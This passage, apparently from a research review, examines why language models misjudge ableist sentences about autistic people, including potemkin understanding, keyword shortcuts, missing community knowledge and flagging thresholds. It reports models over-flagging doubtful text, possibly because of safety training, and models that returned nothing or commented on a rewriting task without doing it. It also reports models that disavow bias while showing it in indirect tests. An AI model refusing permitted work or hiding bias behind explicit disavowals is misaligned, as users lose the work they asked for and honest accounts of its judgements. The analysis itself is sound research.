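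In AUTALIC, by contrast, the most openly accepting annotators tended to call fewer sentences ableist, but there were so few annotators that this could easily be due to who happened to take part. Neither study supports the assumption that people with better attitudes flag more.

Jiang and colleagues also added annotators' attitudes to language models' prompts, which could improve predictions of those annotators' labels if the descriptions were short and well structured. The later persona prompts for sexism and the attitude-weighted AUTALIC labels made only small differences.

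### Which failures look particular to disability

Three problems in detecting ableism also occur with other identity-based harms. Models over-flag quotations and reclaimed words, they tend to treat a group's name as a warning sign, and annotators find it hard to agree on sentences from real conversations. In studies that compare groups directly, disability is sometimes among the easier ones.

Reading medical language as neutral is the failure most likely to be particular to disability. The sentence "I hope scientists find a cure for them soon" is an obvious insult when it is about gay people, but many readers would take it as kindness when it is about autistic people, and someone who accepts the medical model would see nothing wrong with it. A model trained on a great deal of medical writing has seen plenty of examples of the second reading. HateCheck's method can't detect this problem because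 a sentence can't serve as a template if its label depends on which group it is about.

However, Hy4 also excused hostility to other groups, treating hostility to women as personal dislike and hostility to immigrants as comment on policy. In each case, the model gave a familiar, respectable reading to a sentence it would have flagged if it had been about someone else. A medical reading may be the equivalent for disability. It is probably harder to correct than the other two, because doctors use the same words with authority and many disabled people use them about themselves.

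Sexism can also take the form of compliments, which makes pity and patronising praise less distinctive of ableism. None of these studies directly compares sexist and ableist compliments. Researchers could test models on pairs such as "You're very articulate for a woman" and "You're very articulate for an autistic person", labelled by members of each group. If models caught the first and missed the second, that would be good evidence of a weakness specific to ableism rather than a general difficulty with insults that sound polite.

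## Explanations for the divergence

Language models also misapply concepts unrelated to prejudice, such as rhyme schemes and ideas from game theory, so their trouble recognising ableism may partly be a general weakness in applying definitions. People who share a definition of ableism also disagree about which sentences are ableist, so not every disagreement between a model and a label needs a special explanation. Each of six explanations fits some of the findings, and several could be true at once.

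### Defining and applying other concepts

Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define haiku wrongly and misjudge poems in a predictable way. Someone who gives the right definition can usually recognise a haiku. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) examined whether the same inference holds for models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

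They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant text x as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, that only a person with the correct interpretation can get entirely right:

if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it answers every question on a test of that concept correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, passing an exam written for people doesn't show that they understand the subject.

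The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

The researchers doubled the error rate for classification because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so a "potemkin rate" of 1 on that task is equivalent to guessing. The overall rate for classifying was 0.55, meaning 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The rates for generating and editing, which were not doubled, were both 0.40. The table gives all error rates without doubling. Its last column shows how often a model disagreed with its own earlier example of a concept when asked about it in a separate query.

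| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Disagreeing with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

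GPT-4o's answers contradicted each other far more often than DeepSeek-R1's, but the two models made about the same number of classification errors. DeepSeek-R1's errors therefore seem to reflect a consistent but different understanding of ableism more than confusion, although its own examples may have been easier to judge than the test examples.

The part of the study most like AUTALIC used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each writer showed biases such as catastrophising, and the majority view became the label. Some of the models' errors on these posts may be reasonable disagreements with the majority.

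A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. The doubling is defensible, because it corrects for chance much as kappa does. With equal numbers of true and false examples, a doubled rate of 0.55 is the same as a kappa of 0.45. But readers can easily mistake 0.55 for the share of wrong answers. The post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which is a mistake because the researchers had not doubled them.

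The post's main and more serious objection is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. The study also had no human comparison group. The post still describes the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and offers a guess that people would make fewer errors.

This objection is especially strong for ableism. The AUTALIC annotators had a definition and training, but their kappa was only 0.25, so a definition of ableism is clearly not a keystone for people. Unless a sentence is as clear as "At least I am not autistic", a model that defines ableism correctly but disagrees with the label may be doing what a person with the same definition would do.

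### Newer models and unambiguous rules

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models, using ARC puzzles instead of the original concepts. In these puzzles, a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had to write each rule as a computer program, classify pairs of grids and do three other tasks. On 400 public puzzles, the models solved 63% to 89% in the usual way, but passed all five new tasks on only 21% to 58%.

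Part of the drop occurs because a model is less likely to pass every task than any one of them. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five unrelated tasks would pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers report that when a model's program was right and its answer to another task was wrong, the answer contradicted the program 79% of the time. This is expected, because a wrong answer has to contradict a correct rule. The other 21% of cases presumably come from programs that passed the checks without being completely right.

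Beger and colleagues took 20 grid puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and gave it ten new versions of the tasks for each. It failed at least one version for 15 of the 20 puzzles. A strong model can evidently state a rule, apply it correctly and then get another case of the same rule wrong. If this also happens with ableism, occasional errors on clearly ableist sentences would need no explanation specific to ableism.

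### Models that disavow bias

Models can also reject prejudice when asked about it but still show it in indirect tests. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4 appeared unbiased on three standard benchmarks but showed stereotypes in a word association test and a decision test. In the association test, a model might have to match the names John and Sara with words such as "professional" and "kitchen". A stereotyped match doesn't show that the model endorses the stereotype, since it may only reflect which words usually occur together. Biased decisions are harder to explain that way.

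*Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT was asked to reconsider its associations, it immediately pointed out the bias in them. ChatGPT therefore had relevant knowledge that it hadn't used. But a question that hints at an error also encourages a model to find one. A good control would be to ask the same question after unbiased answers.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that more training data and more parameters reduced the bias that models stated openly, while indirect bias tended to grow. Alignment training, which among other things teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, suppressed open bias but had little effect on indirect bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces some indirect bias but not all of it.

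On AUTALIC, GPT-4o was the largest model and the best at recognising ableism. If recognition worked like indirect bias, larger models would be better at defining ableism but no better at recognising it. The reason for the AUTALIC result may be that "Is this sentence ableist?" is a direct question about prejudice, more like the tests that models pass. The hiring conversations that Phutane and colleagues collected are closer to the indirect tests, because nobody mentioned ableism to the models that wrote them.

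### Common definitions and rare labelled cases

A model's training data probably contains many definitions of ableism, most of them similarly worded. It contains far more ordinary sentences about disabled people, but few are labelled as ableist or not. The model could therefore learn to reproduce the definition without learning to classify sentences. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) proposes that this kind of failure occurs because language models use separate pattern-matching pathways to explain a principle and to carry it out, and nothing automatically connects the two. The paper is mainly about symbolic computation and reasoning, so its explanation is only a hypothesis when applied to ableism.

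This explanation predicts that repeating the definition won't help much, that labelled examples will, and that textbook cases will be easy for models. Repeating the definition barely changed scores on AUTALIC, and textbook cases do seem easy. Smith and colleagues note that both people and AI can readily explain what is wrong with "It's so inspiring that you can make your own coffee". In a subtler version from one of their stories, a blind woman called Emily feels "a sense of accomplishment" as her coffee brews. But only 33% of participants called that sentence ableist, so subtle cases are hard or disputed for people too.

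Adding 283 labelled examples to the prompt did not improve recognition on AUTALIC, which seems to count against the explanation, but the choice of examples matters. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models examples similar to each text being classified. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, this raised Mistral 7B's weighted F1 from 0.55 to 0.77. Random examples lowered scores in all 12 comparisons. The AUTALIC experiments used the same large set for every sentence, which is closer to the random condition.

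Even the useful examples may not have taught the models a concept. On the two tasks with large gains, a program that copied the most common label among the most similar examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. Copying would work badly for some ableist sentences. The example most similar to "At least I am not autistic" might well be "I am not autistic", which has the opposite label.

### Words as shortcuts

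A model may judge a sentence by the contexts in which its words usually occur. "Aspie" often appears in insults and in warnings about insults, while "normal" usually appears in approving contexts. Even simple models that represent each word only by the words around it reproduce some of the associations people show on the implicit association test.

If models judge sentences by their charged words, they should give the same label to sentences that share such a word but differ in meaning, and change their answer when a synonym replaces it. False alarms about "aspie" fit the first prediction, and the lower sentiment score for a "blind" neighbour than for a "tall" one fits the second.

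A reliance on charged words doesn't explain why large models rate patronising compliments as ableist, since most of these compliments contain no such words. It also fits poorly with a case in *Algorithmic Fragility*, where two autistic annotators noticed a possibly reclaimed slur in a community meme but none of the models flagged it. A model that relied on charged words should have flagged the slur, unless it didn't recognise the word.

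### Missing information about the speaker or the community

Sometimes a model lacks information about who is speaking, or lacks knowledge that autistic people have. Its judgement may then be reasonable given the information it has. If so, the errors should disappear when the missing fact is added, and people without that fact should make the same errors.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) provides good evidence from another field. It tested recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on documents such as contracts that give familiar words special meanings. In one contract test, the model answered wrongly without the contract's definition and correctly with it. An explanation of the word drafted from the source document brought accuracy to 95%, compared with 71% for one the model wrote from its own knowledge. A model can't work out what a word means to a community by reasoning more about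 its ordinary meaning.

The same distinction could matter for "aspie" or "Autism Speaks". Rizvi and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Fragility* that better prompts cannot close such gaps, because the missing knowledge is "representational". But their published prompts didn't explain what Autism Speaks is, so the experiment didn't test whether adding one sentence would have been enough, as the contract results suggest it might be.

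Missing information can't explain errors on "At least I am not autistic", or why OpenThinker flagged "aspie" after apparently recognising it as reclaimed.

### A different concept, applied consistently

A model might repeat the advocates' definition but judge sentences by the everyday sense of the word, for example "openly insulting to disabled people". Much of its training text treats disability as a misfortune, so the concept it applies could be close to the medical model of disability or to majority opinion. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes this risk in political science, where a researcher may define "protest" precisely and still get labels based on the model's general idea of a protest.

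Such a model would make stable errors, mostly in the same direction. It would not flag medical language as ableist, and its answers would be closer to those of non-disabled people than to those of disabled people. Adding a definition to the prompt would change its answers little.

Mishra and colleagues tested how much models rely on definitions by attaching the definitions to the wrong labels. On news reports of protests, Mistral 7B followed the new definition 11% of the time and kept to the original label 56% of the time. On sentences from party platforms, the figures were 3% and 30%. Fine-tuning Mistral and a small Llama model made them keep to the original labels more often in all six comparisons, but follow the definitions more reliably in only one, by two percentage points. A model fine-tuned on AUTALIC could likewise learn to predict its annotators' votes without applying any definition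 of ableism.

However, telling a model that "rally" now means something else is an odd request. The researchers point out that their audit doesn't test whether a model can adopt new boundaries for a category. Defining ableism to include pity changes the category's boundary but keeps its name, which should be easier for a model to follow than a new meaning for "rally".

In other experiments, models responded more to definitions. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on them, and give an example in which Llama-3 chose whichever label carried the definition of "neutral". However, their scores for GPT-4 with swapped definitions suggest a weaker effect. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He and Brandt, 2026), four models coding political events had an average macro F1 of 0.46 with label names alone and 0.63 with detailed guidance. Replacing a model's existing concept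 may require guidance this detailed.

The best evidence that models have a different concept of ableism towards autistic people is that small models kept treating medical language as acceptable, even when given examples that labelled it ableist. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi and colleagues also found that DeepSeek called non-autistic people "normal" in its explanations. But other findings count against this idea. A model that shared majority opinion would miss ableism, whereas the small models mostly flag too much. In the study of 200 comments, GPT-4's and Llama's ableism ratings were also closer on average to disabled people's ratings than non-disabled people's ratings were.

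### Safety training and the threshold for flagging

Safety training teaches models to avoid offensive text. It might also lead a model to treat a missed insult as worse than a false alarm, and so to flag anything doubtful. Such a model could still rank sentences correctly by how ableist they are, but its threshold for flagging them would be too low.

A rough calculation can test this. Suppose that a model gives each sentence an internal score, and that the scores of ableist and harmless sentences follow bell curves of equal width. The shares it flags then imply how often a random ableist sentence would score higher than a random harmless one:

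separation = Φ((z(share of ableist flagged) − z(share of harmless flagged)) / √2)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, and Φ converts it back. GPT-4o flagged 61% of the ableist AUTALIC sentences and about 21% of the others, so its separation is Φ((0.28 + 0.81) / 1.41) = 0.78, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

| | Ableist flagged | Harmless flagged | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
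| GPT-4o | 61% | 21% | 0.78 |
| Tenth annotator (estimated) | 44% | 10% | 0.78 |
| Llama Guard 3 (estimated) | 22% | 4% | 0.76 |
| Average of the 56 combinations in the 2026 follow-up | 53% | 38% | 0.61 |

By this estimate, GPT-4o separates the sentences about as well as another trained student would, but has a lower threshold for calling a sentence ableist. The lower threshold is therefore a good explanation of its false alarms, but a shifted threshold is a poor explanation of the smaller models' results in the follow-up. Their average separation is about 0.61. Averaging models with different thresholds makes this figure somewhat too low, but a typical smaller model would still not be a good classifier at any threshold.

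It is less clear that safety training moves the threshold. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flags very little. *Algorithmic Fragility* attributes a sanitised picture of autistic speech to safety training, based on models that were asked to rewrite posts in an autistic voice. Some returned nothing, some commented on the task instead of doing it, and one invented stereotyped content. Rizvi and colleagues found that these failures depended more on the type of training than on model size. But each kind of failure came from only one or two models, and the one that invented content, Dolphin Mistral, is an "uncensored" version. Rewriting a post is also a different skill from judging it.

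### Small models, answer formats and disputed labels

The studies' methods may create part of the gap. Most of the models tested on AUTALIC are small, some had to explain their answers in under five words, and annotators disagreed on many labels. If so, the gap should shrink with larger models, looser word limits and sentences that annotators agree on.

Prompt format alone can produce errors that look like over-flagging. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, given a prompt with worked examples, answered "yes" for 304 of 308 contract clauses when asked whether they contained a promise not to sue. On half of those clauses, its accuracy was 54% with the examples and 93% without them. Nothing in a contract clause should trigger a model's safety training, so a high rate of positive answers doesn't have to come from excessive caution about offence.

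The wording and order of a prompt also affect models' answers. When He and Brandt reversed the order of the entries in their guidance but kept the content the same, 21.2% of the models' answers changed. In *Beyond Keywords*, models that could choose "needs more context or unrelated" often used it interchangeably with "not ableist". Autistic annotators in *Algorithmic Fragility* sometimes considered several readings of an ambiguous sentence without settling on one, while most models called it anti-autistic. Annotators can't record this kind of doubt when they have to choose between two labels.

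Larger models and clearer material seem to help, judging by GPT-4o's results on AUTALIC and on the annotated stories. But large models still sometimes fail on clear material. GPT-4o gave the fashion compliment a much lower ableism rating in Hindi, and Hy4 failed to flag an obvious attack on women.

### One sentence under each explanation

Mistral missed the ableism in the Reddit writer's sentence about being "very low on the scale" and therefore "basically normal", and interpreted it as "normalizing" neurotypes. Each explanation gives a different reason why a model might make this mistake and suggests a different change that should correct it.

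| Explanation | Why the model passes the sentence | What should change its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recited definition | It has seen few labelled sentences of this kind | Similar sentences with labels |
| Word shortcut | "Normal" is a positive word | Replacing "normal" with "not defective" |
| Missing information | It doesn't know that many autistic people object to being ranked by severity | A note explaining the objection |
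| Different concept | It sees mild autism as good news, like a mild illness | Detailed guidance that rules out this view |
| Shifted threshold | It notices a problem but sets too high a bar for flagging | A rating scale, or a lower cut-off |
| Test conditions | It noticed the problem but had no room to say so, or its reading is a reasonable minority view | A longer answer, or more human judges |

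Safety training doesn't easily explain the result for this sentence, because training that makes a model flag anything doubtful should have made Mistral flag it. A threshold also can't explain why a model passes this sentence but flags "I'm an aspie", since a threshold low enough to catch the first would still flag the second.

Mistral's short explanation is consistent with two causes. The model may have responded to the word "normal", or it may have interpreted the comparison correctly but judged it acceptable under a different concept, such as a medical concept of autism. Replacing "normal" with "not defective" would help to tell these apart, because it removes the pleasant word but keeps the meaning. A model with a medical concept of autism should still judge the sentence acceptable.

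### Explanations that current data cannot separate

A model may recite the definition of ableism without applying it, or its concept of ableism may differ from the definition it gives. Either would explain why it defines the term correctly, misjudges sentences and improves little when the definition is repeated. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could first ask the model whether the writer treats being less autistic as better, and then whether the sentence is ableist. If it answers "yes" and then "no", it identifies the attitude but doesn't class it as ableism, which suggests a different concept. If the first question alone changes its verdict, it probably had the right concept but wasn't using it.

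For "aspie", it is hard to separate the effect of reacting to individual words from the effect of safety training, because a model may have learned during safety training to treat the word as dangerous. Testing the same model on the same sentences before and after safety training would help separate them. Comparing Llama Guard with Dolphin Llama-3 only roughly approximates that test.

Missing information could also explain why models wrongly flag sentences containing "aspie" as ableist, since a model that can't tell whether the writer is autistic has some reason to be careful. Adding "I'm autistic" to the sentences would test this. If a model then stops flagging them, it needed the information, but if it continues, it is probably reacting to the word.

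When a sentence uses medical language, it is equally hard to tell whether a model differs from the annotators because it has a different concept of ableism or because the label is disputed. If a model labels a sentence not ableist when two of three annotators called it ableist, it may be applying the medical model of disability, or its label may simply match that of the third annotator, who had the same training as the other two. AUTALIC's individual votes could help, since a model with a medical concept should also label medical language not ableist when all three annotators called it ableist. But all three agreed on only about 60 ableist sentences, with or without medical language, which may be too few to tell.
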